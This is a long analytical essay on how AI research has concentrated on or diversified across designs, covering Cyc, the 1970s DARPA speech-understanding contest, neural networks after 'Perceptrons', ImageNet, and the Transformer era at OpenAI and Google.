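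Lenat came to believe that the missing ingredient was common sense. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he said that around 1983 he had noticed almost every branch of AI hitting "the same brick wall". His answer was a threshold argument:

1. People don't run out of ideas as AM and Eurisko did, because they can draw analogies from everything they know about ordinary life.
2. A program could learn most of this by reading, but writers leave out what everybody knows. Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.
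3. A program therefore needs a lot of common sense before it can understand ordinary text.
4. People have to enter that first stock of knowledge by hand. Once the program has enough, it can read for itself, and whatever it learns will make the next text easier to understand.

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Texas. According to the IT History Society, he estimated in 1986 that it would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work, though other accounts say 1,000 person-years. An obituary reproduced in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* says that he and his collaborators spent more than 2,000 person-years and wrote more than 25 million rules. That was more than 100 times as many rules as he had estimated, but Cyc had not begun to learn rapidly.

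People were still entering knowledge into Cyc more than 30 years after the project began. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a member of the company that took over Cyc describes interviewing experts and reading documents for each new customer. The system did have uses. For example, it flagged a possible case of insider trading after inferring that two people probably knew each other, because an office chart showed they had once sat side by side.

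Recent assessments differ over how much of the idea survives. Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), counts about 30 million assertions and $200 million in spending, and concludes that the project failed. Stephen Wolfram, who had never managed to use Cyc himself, called it "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, defends the goal and argues that someone still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. Large language models have since undermined the third step of Lenat's argument by learning a great deal about everyday life from ordinary text, without people first entering common sense by hand.

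The threshold argument is hard to disprove because its supporters can always say the threshold is further away. Suppose that in 1984 an observer gave even odds that a threshold existed and, if it did, thought it equally likely to be at 100,000, 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion assertions.

| Assertions entered without a takeoff | Chance that a threshold exists |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
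| 1 million | 38% |
| 30 million | 29% |

Cyc reached about a million assertions in 1994. Its growth to thirty times that size lowered the observer's estimate by only nine more points, and each further test takes more work than the last. At Cyc's average rate so far, reaching 100 million assertions would take about another 4,700 person-years.

Testing whether learning was getting easier would have been cheaper. Lenat's team could have run one reading program on the same unfamiliar articles with a tenth of Cyc's knowledge, then half, then all of it, and counted the correct facts it extracted each time. If the argument was right, the count should have risen faster and faster. Running the same articles through a rival program that learned from word statistics would have shown whether the hand-entered knowledge was worth the labour. OpenAI's later bet on language models also depended on scale,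 but researchers could judge that bet by measuring how each larger model performed. Cyc never took part in the public tests on which other AI systems competed.

Cyc failed mostly because of its design. The project's focus on a single approach probably prolonged the failure, since Lenat had committed to hand-written knowledge, rejected neural networks, and had no second team working on an alternative. For AI research as a whole, though, Cyc added to the diversity of designs. It cost about $5 million a year on average and left nearly everyone else free to try something different. A stubborn researcher like Lenat can help a field by keeping an unpopular option alive, and Hanson was still defending Cyc in 2008.

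### How much can three failures show?

These cases are all famous programmes, and they are famous partly because they were large and their results were disappointing. Small AI projects of the 1980s also failed, but few people wrote histories of them. A fair comparison would need a list of both concentrated and scattered programmes, drawn up before anyone knew the results. Britain's Alvey Programme, which began in 1984 in response to the Japanese project, would belong on that list. It supported a range of computing research rather than one technology, and it didn't produce a thinking machine either.

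The three cases also aren't independent. All of them started in the early 1980s, used computers far slower than today's, and relied wholly or partly on people writing down rules and facts. If that approach couldn't have worked on those computers, one mistake explains much of why all three failed.

Ambitious research usually fails in any case. Roland and Shiman estimate that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. If the same rate applied to all projects this ambitious, concentrated or not, there would be a 61% chance that three chosen at random all failed.

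## What happened when rival designs were tested against each other?

DARPA organised an earlier programme differently from Strategic Computing. In 1971 it set a single target for computers that understand speech, paid several teams to reach it with whatever designs they liked, and tested the results five years later.

### Speech understanding, 1971–1976

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers, who included Allen Newell, cut this to 1,000 words and a limited number of speakers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project.

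By 1976, a system had to accept speech without pauses between words, spoken in a quiet room and on a narrow subject. It had to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

Uncertainty about sounds quickly turns into uncertainty about whole phrases. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives the example of a listener who can't tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so must consider four phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Carnegie Mellon University built two systems that handled this problem in very different ways.

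Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, words or grammar. The programs wrote rated guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could extend or revise them. A scheduler repeatedly chose the most promising step to run next. Developers could add a new kind of knowledge by writing another program.

Harpy combined nearly all its knowledge in advance. In 13 hours of computing time, a compiler merged the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into one network of 15,000 points, in which every path was a sentence the system could recognise. Harpy then matched the recorded sound against the network from left to right, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one. New kinds of knowledge were hard to add because they had to fit the network, but the search was fast.

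| System | Developer | Average number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood | Instructions per second of speech (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's target | – | – | under 10% | 300 |
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | Bolt, Beranek and Newman | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% | 92 |

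Harpy beat the target for accuracy and used less than a tenth of the computing power allowed. But the table doesn't rank all four designs fairly, because the teams chose different tasks. Harpy and Hearsay-II searched for documents, while HWIM planned trips with a grammar that allowed far more sentences. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate also reflects just two mistakes in 22 test sentences.

Even the average in the third column is a poor guide to difficulty. Frederick Jelinek, who led a rival speech group at IBM, called it a "false measure" in Jelinek (2009), *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. Suppose nine of the ten words in a sentence are completely predictable and the tenth could be any of 321 words. The average number of choices is 33, but the system has almost nothing to work out for nine of the words. IBM used perplexity instead, which for this sentence is the tenth root of 321, or about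 1.8. This means the sentence is about as hard as one with fewer than two equally likely choices for every word.

Harpy and Hearsay-II did share a task and test data, so their results are easier to compare. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, gave three likely reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. Harpy's efficient search could keep more possibilities open, and it had better rules for how sounds change where words meet. Its developers had also settled on its structure earlier and could test it more easily, so they had found and corrected more faults. Only the first is clearly an advantage of the design, since Hearsay-II could have used the same rules and its developers could have spent longer on testing.

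Harpy came out of a smaller competition inside Carnegie Mellon. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy estimated that a designer's choices could produce between a million and 100 million possible systems. His group therefore built several "throw-away" systems instead of perfecting one. The first, Hearsay-I, got 69% of sentences wrong on average across a wide range of tasks. The second, Dragon, got 51% wrong but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy combined the best features of the two, including Dragon's single network. One project had tried several designs and learned from all of them, without a separate organisation for each.

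DARPA nevertheless ended the programme in 1976 without funding the second five years. It had not settled the details of the test at the start, and its officials had never agreed on what a good score would prove, so scoring well did little for the winners. Some of its managers thought the programme had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, one of Roberts's advisers, said that it had met its main objectives but hadn't produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

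### The design that won later

The most successful speech products of the 1990s used statistical methods, which few researchers favoured in 1976. Some of their supporters were inside the programme, including James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, who had based Dragon on the probabilities of sounds and words following one another. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one point to the next.

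IBM's group attended DARPA's meetings but didn't compete. It treated recognition as a guess about which words W had produced the recorded sound A, and chose the W that made

P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first term is the chance that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the chance that anyone would say those words at all. A linguist in the group promised to supply "a little grammar" for the second term but never did, so IBM counted sequences of three words in a large body of text. If "read the" appears 1,000 times and "read the report" 30 times, the estimated chance of "report" after "read the" is 3%. Many reasonable sequences never appear in the text, so the group also used the frequencies of pairs and single words to avoid giving them a probability of zero.

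By 1984 IBM had a system that recognised 5,000 words almost as fast as people spoke them, though they had to pause between words. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly better than Harpy and the other DARPA systems. The 1976 scores don't support that, and Jelinek had a stake in the question because IBM had hired Baker, but he was right about which approach would improve more.

DARPA resumed speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. This time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance how to run the tests, which they repeated every year. Companies and universities outside the programme also took part. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, but that this may have narrowed the range of approaches. It concluded that funders should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones, because nobody could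 have predicted that statistical methods would win.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

The first dispute over neural networks was mostly about proofs and expectations, whereas speech researchers had scores to argue about. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold.

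Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of perceptrons in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Suppose a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold T should answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

1. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so T can't be negative.
2. When only one input is on, the answer should be yes, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than T.
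3. When both are on, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is then also greater than T, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes.

A second layer of adjustable connections removes this limit. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another that both are, and a third can combine their outputs. But researchers in the 1960s had no good method for training several layers at once. Minsky and Papert judged larger networks unpromising too, though this was an intuition they didn't prove.

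Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that the field's trouble had started before the book that is often blamed for its collapse. By the mid-1960s researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks and had failed to overcome them. Bernard Widrow's group had turned to other engineering problems, and a team at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to robots controlled by symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. Of the three main American projects, only Rosenblatt's was still committed to neural networks when the book came out.

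The book's argument may have contributed to the earlier departures, although the book itself came too late to cause them. Minsky and Papert had been making their criticisms publicly for years, and Olazaran counts these among the causes of the earlier crisis. He thinks the book's main effect was to close the debate, because readers took a result about single-layer networks to apply to all neural networks. Minsky later said that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those", while Papert complained that AI researchers had read too much into it. Both were speaking long afterwards, and neural networks were back in fashion when Papert spoke.

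Symbolic AI also had DARPA's backing, and the laboratories DARPA funded controlled much of the access to computers. Ordinary computers carried out one step at a time, which suited symbolic programs much better than neural networks, whose units all work at once. The lack of a training method for neural networks was a real technical failure, and it gave funders a good reason to spend less on them, though not to spend almost nothing. This evidence comes from Olazaran, but it suggests he is wrong to hold that technical superiority is the result of winning a scientific controversy and therefore can't explain the win.

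Rosenblatt died in 1971. A few people carried on with neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg, a professor at MIT until 1975, and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland. Much of the remaining work was closer to brain science than to AI. Few researchers were left to produce the evidence that could have changed the others' minds, as in Zollman's models of communities that abandon an option too early. Paul Werbos worked out a method for training several layers in the 1970s but met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks.

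In the early 1980s, the System Development Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded a group at the University of California, San Diego, that revived the field. An official at the naval office later recalled that the money came "when nobody was sure that what they were doing would amount to anything". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks of several layers with back-propagation, a method similar to Werbos's. The method works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each connection slightly. DARPA began to fund neural networks only after the group had made its main discoveries.

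A public contest in 1970 would probably not have saved neural network research, because nobody could yet train the kind of network that later won. The research needed a small amount of long-term funding instead.

### ImageNet, 2012

Some researchers remained unconvinced by back-propagation. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton and two other pioneers of deep learning, who recall that mainstream computer vision researchers had "largely forsaken" the main kind of neural network for images until a contest in 2012.

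The contest used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010, the organisers gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, such as bananas or ping-pong balls. They also released test images but kept the labels secret. Each team's program could suggest five labels per image, and it made an error if none was right. Teams sent their answers to a server and learned the results when the contest ended. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes these rules.

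| Year | Winning team | Error rate | Entries using deep neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | None |
| 2012 | SuperVision | 16.4% | One |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | The vast majority |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Almost all |

Until 2012, the leading teams described images with features that people had designed, such as patterns of edges, and trained a fairly simple program to classify the images from those features. The SuperVision team was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable weights and learned its own features from the colours of the pixels. It made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, whose error rate was 26.2%. The next two teams were within a percentage point of the runner-up, and the established designs had more or less stopped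 improving.

In 2013, nine teams beat SuperVision's score from the year before. The University of Oxford's team cut its error rate from 27.0% to 15.2%, and the University of Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. Twenty-four teams took part that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The shift to neural networks was less complete in the harder task of finding every object in a picture. Amsterdam won that part of the 2013 contest with a system still built largely on hand-designed features, which used a neural network to rescore its results.

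In 2015 the winning error rate fell to 3.57%, below a trained person's rate of about 5%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, because there was "a lot of stigma" around it. We can't test this claim, but the speed of the switch supports it. Back-propagation had been available for 26 years, and one result on a test that everyone understood persuaded most of the contestants to switch in about a year.

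### Choosing designs by public score

ImageNet followed a pattern that DARPA had helped to establish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a task, a standard set of data divided into training and test examples, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Because everyone uses the same data, a large difference in scores probably comes from the design. Secret test labels make it harder to succeed by memorising the answers. Sceptics can see that a rival's design works without accepting the theory behind it or trusting the rival's own report of success.

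Open entry matters just as much, because a funder who shares the prevailing view may never fund the design that would overturn it. The DARPA speech contest of the 1970s mainly compared teams that DARPA had chosen to fund, while ImageNet was open to almost anyone. In 2013 a one-person consultancy came within two points of the ImageNet winner, and a team of a self-employed entrant and a high-school student got 82% of the images wrong, at no cost to anyone else.

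A contest like this lets a field start with many designs and concentrate on one once there is good evidence for it, as models of transient diversity recommend. But someone has to fund the designs until they are ready to compete. Neural networks looked like an inexpensive discovery at ImageNet because decades of work on them had already been done.

The choice of test also affects which design wins. PASCAL, an older image contest, had about 20,000 images in 20 categories. AlexNet would have had around 3,000 adjustable weights per image there, compared with about 50 on ImageNet. Trained on PASCAL alone, it would probably have memorised the examples and learned little that applied to new ones. ImageNet's larger collection of images helped to show that neural networks were better, and it also changed the problem to one that suited them.

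A single score leaves out other things people want from a design, such as low energy use or results they can explain. *Position* (2026) also warns that small leads are often unreliable, because a different test set or random starting point can reverse them. This affects contests in which the leading entries are a fraction of a point apart, but hardly affects the ten-point gap of 2012.

Once one design has won, researchers also have less reason to work on the others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that several established methods faded around 2014 partly because benchmarks favour designs that improve reliably with more data and computing power. When publication depends on the top score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". It is hard to tell how much was lost when these methods faded. Researchers had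 good reason to stop using methods for image recognition once neural networks had clearly beaten them at it, but much less reason to drop them for other problems.

Hardware can also affect which design wins. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. SuperVision trained its network on graphics chips, which can do many simple calculations at once. Its advantage came from the match between the chips and the network, not from access to the chips alone, since an Amsterdam team had used one in 2011 to train an older design. In the 1960s, hardware had put neural networks at a disadvantage because they had to run on computers built to take one step at a time.

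If the aim is to get a working AI soon, a design that runs well on existing chips has a real advantage, and it is right to reward that in a contest. The danger comes later because, Hooker argues, as chips become more specialised, it costs more to try anything they weren't made for. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to the Transformer, the design behind today's dominant language models, and warns that chips optimised for it could hold back better designs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers should prepare methods for chips that don't exist yet and help to design them. But ordinary processors overtook Japan's Fifth Generation machines, so it would be safer to test an unusual design in simulation before building chips for it.

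A yearly contest can also eliminate a design that starts badly but improves quickly. For example, an established design might have an error rate of 25% and remove a twentieth of its remaining errors each year, while a newcomer starts at 40% and removes a fifth.

| Years of work | Established design | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 20.5% |

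A funder who stopped funding the losing design after any of the first three tests would have dropped the better design. Ranking designs by their rate of improvement would avoid this mistake only if the early rate continued. New designs often improve quickly at first and then stall. In the 1970s, neural networks would have ranked poorly on both current score and rate of improvement. They survived because a few universities and funders kept supporting them without requiring them to win.

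## Has the field settled on one design too early?

By 2014 neural networks were the leading method for image recognition, but they still came in many forms. Most of those that handled language were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier ones. During training, such a network can't process the thousandth word of a text until it has processed the 999 before it. The Transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, compares words directly with one another, so it can process every position in a training text at once. This suits graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel, and it made much larger training runs practical.

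Larger runs also brought predictable gains. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell by roughly 11% each time they increased computing power tenfold. A team could train several small models and extend the trend to estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. Building the larger model was still a gamble, because the team couldn't tell from the trend what else it would be able to do.

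### How OpenAI and Google shared out their chips

Google employed the Transformer's inventors and had plenty of computing power, but OpenAI built GPT-3, by far the largest language model of 2020. David Luan worked at both companies, leading engineering at OpenAI for more than two years and then Google's work on language models for a year.

In the 2024 interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan blamed the way Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI groups, divided its chips. Under a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace, each researcher had credits to spend on computing time, and supply and demand set the price. Anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop their own work. Even if each of 19 colleagues had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree was

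0.9¹⁹ = 14%.

OpenAI's managers instead chose a few ambitious goals, moved people and chips towards whatever was working, and closed down what wasn't. They cared little about novelty. Luan recalls that the GPT-2 paper described the model in about a paragraph, because it was a standard Transformer, and that he expected established researchers to dislike this. Throughout GPT-3's development, he worried that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, was doing the same research at Google and would finish first. Luan thinks Google would have won easily if it had given Shazeer half its AI chips.

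Luan had led the winning side and later founded a competitor to both companies, but Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, largely supports his account. Dean told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that he "somewhat" agreed. He had written a short memo calling it stupid to fragment the company's resources. At the time, teams in Brain and elsewhere in Google Research were building language models and models that handled images as well as text, while DeepMind, Google's other main AI group, was building its own versions of both. This divided the company's best people as well as its chips. Dean proposed a single model that could do everything, which became Gemini.

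Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, which Alba and Love (2023) described as its latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who became head of the merged group, promised in the announcement, *Google DeepMind*, that "one focused team" with Google's computing resources would speed up progress. Hassabis also wanted simpler decision-making, according to a separate post by Google DeepMind (2023). A year later, Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped to accelerate Gemini, and he credited a related merger of infrastructure teams with "smarter compute allocation".

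The merger changed how people worked as well as who employed them. In The Transcript Desk's 2026 conversation *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Koray Kavukcuoglu recalls that AI research was more academic ten years earlier, and that exploration mattered more than how a team was organised. By the time of the merger, he thought building a leading model required a "focused operation". Shazeer, by then back at Google, preferred one unified team to "five small, fragmented ones".

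Google was about six weeks behind OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Nobody can say how far behind it would have been without the merger, because it could also learn from its rivals' successes. The merged team has started to break up. Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, Tech Brew reports, and Dean left in August to start his own company.

Both rivalry and concentration helped the Transformer succeed. Google's loose organisation gave small groups the freedom to invent it, OpenAI concentrated its resources and showed what the design could do at a large scale, and Google then copied OpenAI's approach for fear of falling behind. A single national project in 2018 that used Brain's credit system might have gone on dividing its chips for years, because no competitor would have shown it what a large run could achieve. A project run like OpenAI would have avoided that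 mistake, but it might have concentrated on something other than the Transformer, as OpenAI did in its early years when it put much of its effort into training AI to play the video game Dota 2.

### How narrow did research become?

The most detailed measurement covers the years before ChatGPT. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed 1.84 million papers posted to the online archive arXiv by August 2020. They started with about 89,000 papers in four core AI categories and added papers from other fields that used the same technical terms unusually often. A program then sorted the abstracts into 750 topics by finding words that tended to appear together, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too general to be useful.

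They measured diversity in three ways, each with three different settings.

| Measure | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| Balance | Papers are spread evenly over the topics |
| Weitzman | The topics differ greatly, even if some have few papers |
| Rao–Stirling | Papers are spread evenly over topics that differ greatly |

The second measure comes from the same Weitzman who found the rule for choosing which box to open. The third is closest to what a planner would want to know. It adds up

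pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

for every pair of different topics, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the topics' shares of all papers and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Suppose half of all papers are about one kind of language model and half about a very similar kind, at a distance of 0.1. Counting the pair in both orders, the score is 0.05. If the second half were about logic programming instead, at a distance of 0.9, the score would be 0.45, although there are still only two topics.

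Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years even as the field grew quickly. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, on ethics and on uses in fields such as health. Topics linked to symbolic methods made up a shrinking share of AI research, while vision and language grew.

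An approach can make up a shrinking share of AI research even as the amount of research on it grows. About 60% of the AI papers in the study appeared after 2018. If the field grows tenfold while symbolic AI falls from 20% of its papers to 5%, the number of papers on symbolic AI still rises to two and a half times its earlier level.

The study also measured topics rather than designs. If hospitals, banks and farms all start using the Transformer, researchers will write about more topics while relying on fewer designs, and measured diversity could rise. The study gave a paper by two students the same weight as one about a vast training run. By 2026 the largest runs were much less diverse than the papers, since every leading model used the Transformer.

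Klinger and colleagues attribute the narrowing partly to researchers' incentives. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when society would gain from maintaining an alternative. Someone who maintains the alternative has to invest in it now, but much of the benefit goes to other people if the field ever has to switch.

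Chips add to the problem. Dean says a new AI chip takes about two years to reach a data centre and then stays in use for three to five more, so designers try to predict what calculations people will run two to six years ahead. Researchers in turn adapt their models to the chips they have. Google sometimes adds a speculative feature if it takes up little of the chip, which leaves a small opening for unusual designs.

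### What the critics object to

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60% saw a role for symbolic methods in any system that approached human-like reasoning.

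The 76% may be based on fewer people than the survey's size suggests. Van der Weij notes that 475 people took part, 67% of them working mainly in universities and 19% in companies. But respondents could choose which themes to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the section on AI with physical bodies, and 36% answered the one described in *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI section drew a similar response, the 76% is based on answers from about 150 to 170 people.

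The survey question is also ambiguous. Someone who expected Transformers to reach AGI, but only after companies changed how they train them, could reasonably answer that scaling alone was unlikely to work. A survey of mostly academics will also find more doubters than a survey of company staff would. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, said in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies using them.

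The best-known critics don't all make the same objection:

- Ben Goertzel, who started OpenCog, objects to duplication. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* (2026), he calls the spending wasteful because "all these LLMs are kind of doing about the same thing". He also thinks current models lack an essential ability, which is to keep learning from experience after training.
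- Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to relying on language. He told Barfield that "we are not going to get to human-level AI" just by scaling up language models. He prefers systems that learn to predict how the physical world will change.
- François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, objects to the research that never happened. He argued in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years, because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and language models had drawn people away from everything else.
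- Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, object to using neural networks alone. They expect more reliable reasoning from systems that combine them with explicit symbols and rules.

Chollet's estimate is the hardest to check, because it depends on ideas that nobody developed. His two causes also need different remedies. Publishing more would help rivals learn from one another but wouldn't create new designs. Funding other designs would help even if every company kept its results secret.

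Some critics now have money to test their own ideas. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. David Silver, who led Google's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has raised a similar amount for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns mainly from trial and error instead of human writing. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that fit a few examples. Another company, Noeri, says it is building AI that keeps learning after release.

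A billion dollars is five times what Cyc spent in nearly four decades, and enough for serious experiments. But Barfield reports that companies are spending hundreds of billions on computing hardware, so $2 billion for two laboratories would be 1% or less of that. A new laboratory also doesn't always mean a new design. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Pichai and Hassabis describe the company that Dean is founding with Sanjay Ghemawat, with Google as a founding investor, as a way to accelerate discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, which leaves it free to use the Transformer.

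Large companies also do some of this exploration themselves. Goertzel says that researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft are working on alternatives that might learn continually, and he praises DeepMind's "incredible diversity". So Google has concentrated its largest training runs on one design but kept people who understand others. It is less clear whether those people could get enough chips to test an alternative at full scale.

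### Which predictions of a plateau failed?

Some critics expected progress to slow much sooner than it has. A commentary in Fortune (2025) collected signs that "pure scaling" was hitting a wall. It quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said in November 2024 that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". It also quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said more cautiously that scaling laws, the trends linking a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, were observations and might not hold for ever.

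| Claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models are near a ceiling on capabilities (Andreessen, 2024) | Wrong. METR's measure of task length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours |
| Pure scaling of data and computing power is hitting a wall (Fortune, 2025) | Unclear, because companies changed their training methods at the same time |
| Scaling language models won't produce human-level AI (LeCun, 2025) | Not settled |
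| AI that outstrips humans could arrive as early as 2026 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) | Hasn't happened, with less than a month left |

Mathematics is the clearest example of a supposed limit that models have passed. Dean said in February 2026 that models had struggled two years earlier with school problems about how many rabbits someone has. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, Google used one specialised system for geometry and another that worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In 2025 it used a single general model, close to the one it sold to customers but with more computing time for each problem. By early 2026, Dean said, models were also working on research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

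These results count against the view that a neural network needs a separate symbolic system to reason well about mathematics, but they don't rule out a weaker version of it. AI agents routinely use ordinary software to run code and check results, so many useful systems already combine a neural network with explicit rules. Belle and Marcus could count these systems as successes for their approach, while someone at Google could say that the network does nearly all the reasoning.

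Mathematics and programming also have an unusual advantage, because a computer can often check the answer. Agents do much less well on messier work, as OpenAI's own records showed. The critics' remaining case is therefore strongest for tasks that can't be scored automatically, or that require a system to keep learning over months.

Gizmodo quotes Gary Marcus saying that "pure scaling will not get us to AGI". Even if he is right, this may matter little in practice, because no leading company relies on pure scaling any more.

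### What has changed inside the Transformer's shell

GPT-2 was a plain language model. Gemini still uses a Transformer, but Google has changed most of what surrounds it.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Gemini (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Transformer that uses only some of its parts for each input |
| Input and output | Text | Text, images, audio and video |
| Training | Predicting the next word | Prediction, then reinforcement learning |
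| Typical use | Continuing a piece of text | Carrying out long tasks with tools |

Reinforcement learning is the most important change for this debate because it came from a rival line of research. In its simplest form for mathematics, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to play Dota 2, and DeepMind had used it for AlphaGo. Luan thinks reinforcement learning was a terrible way to reach AGI from scratch, because the system had to rediscover everything people already knew. Language models provided a shortcut by learning from what people had written, and reinforcement learning could then improve how they used that knowledge.

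This history supports both sides of the debate. Concentrating on language models gave reinforcement learning something worth improving. But if everyone had switched to predicting text in 2018 and forgotten reinforcement learning, the field would have had to reinvent it a few years later. Klinger and colleagues also argue for diversity because new technologies often combine ideas from separate traditions. They note that AlphaGo combined deep learning with an older kind of search.

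Whether the field has one design therefore depends on what someone expects to fail. If the weakness is how the Transformer handles long texts, all the leading models share it, and reinforcement learning won't remove it. If the weakness was that models only imitated human writing, companies have already partly addressed it without changing the network. Dean also mentions language models that refine many words at once instead of writing one at a time, though these might still use a Transformer.

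Goertzel's example of continual learning is harder to settle. Today's models can learn within a conversation, but their numerical settings generally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Dean describes giving Gemini material on a language with about 120 speakers and almost no written text, after which it could start to use the language. But the model loses this knowledge afterwards unless someone supplies the material again. Keeping better notes might be enough for an AI that does research for a week, but not for one that has to develop the judgement a scientist gains over ten years. No one has shown this either way.

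Companies can also combine existing models without waiting for a new design. Sakana AI's Fugu sends parts of a task to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sakana says Fugu outperforms comparable systems on tests of programming and scientific knowledge. This approach makes use of differences between the companies' models, but it offers much less protection against a flaw in the Transformer, which all three companies use.

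### Would a neglected design have done as well?

The Transformer's success shows that it works, but gives little evidence of how well other designs would have worked with similar support. Klinger and colleagues describe a comparable case in nuclear power, where early military demand favoured reactors cooled by ordinary water. These became standard even though the design was less suitable for civilian power stations. They generate a lot of electricity, but that doesn't show the alternatives would have generated less.

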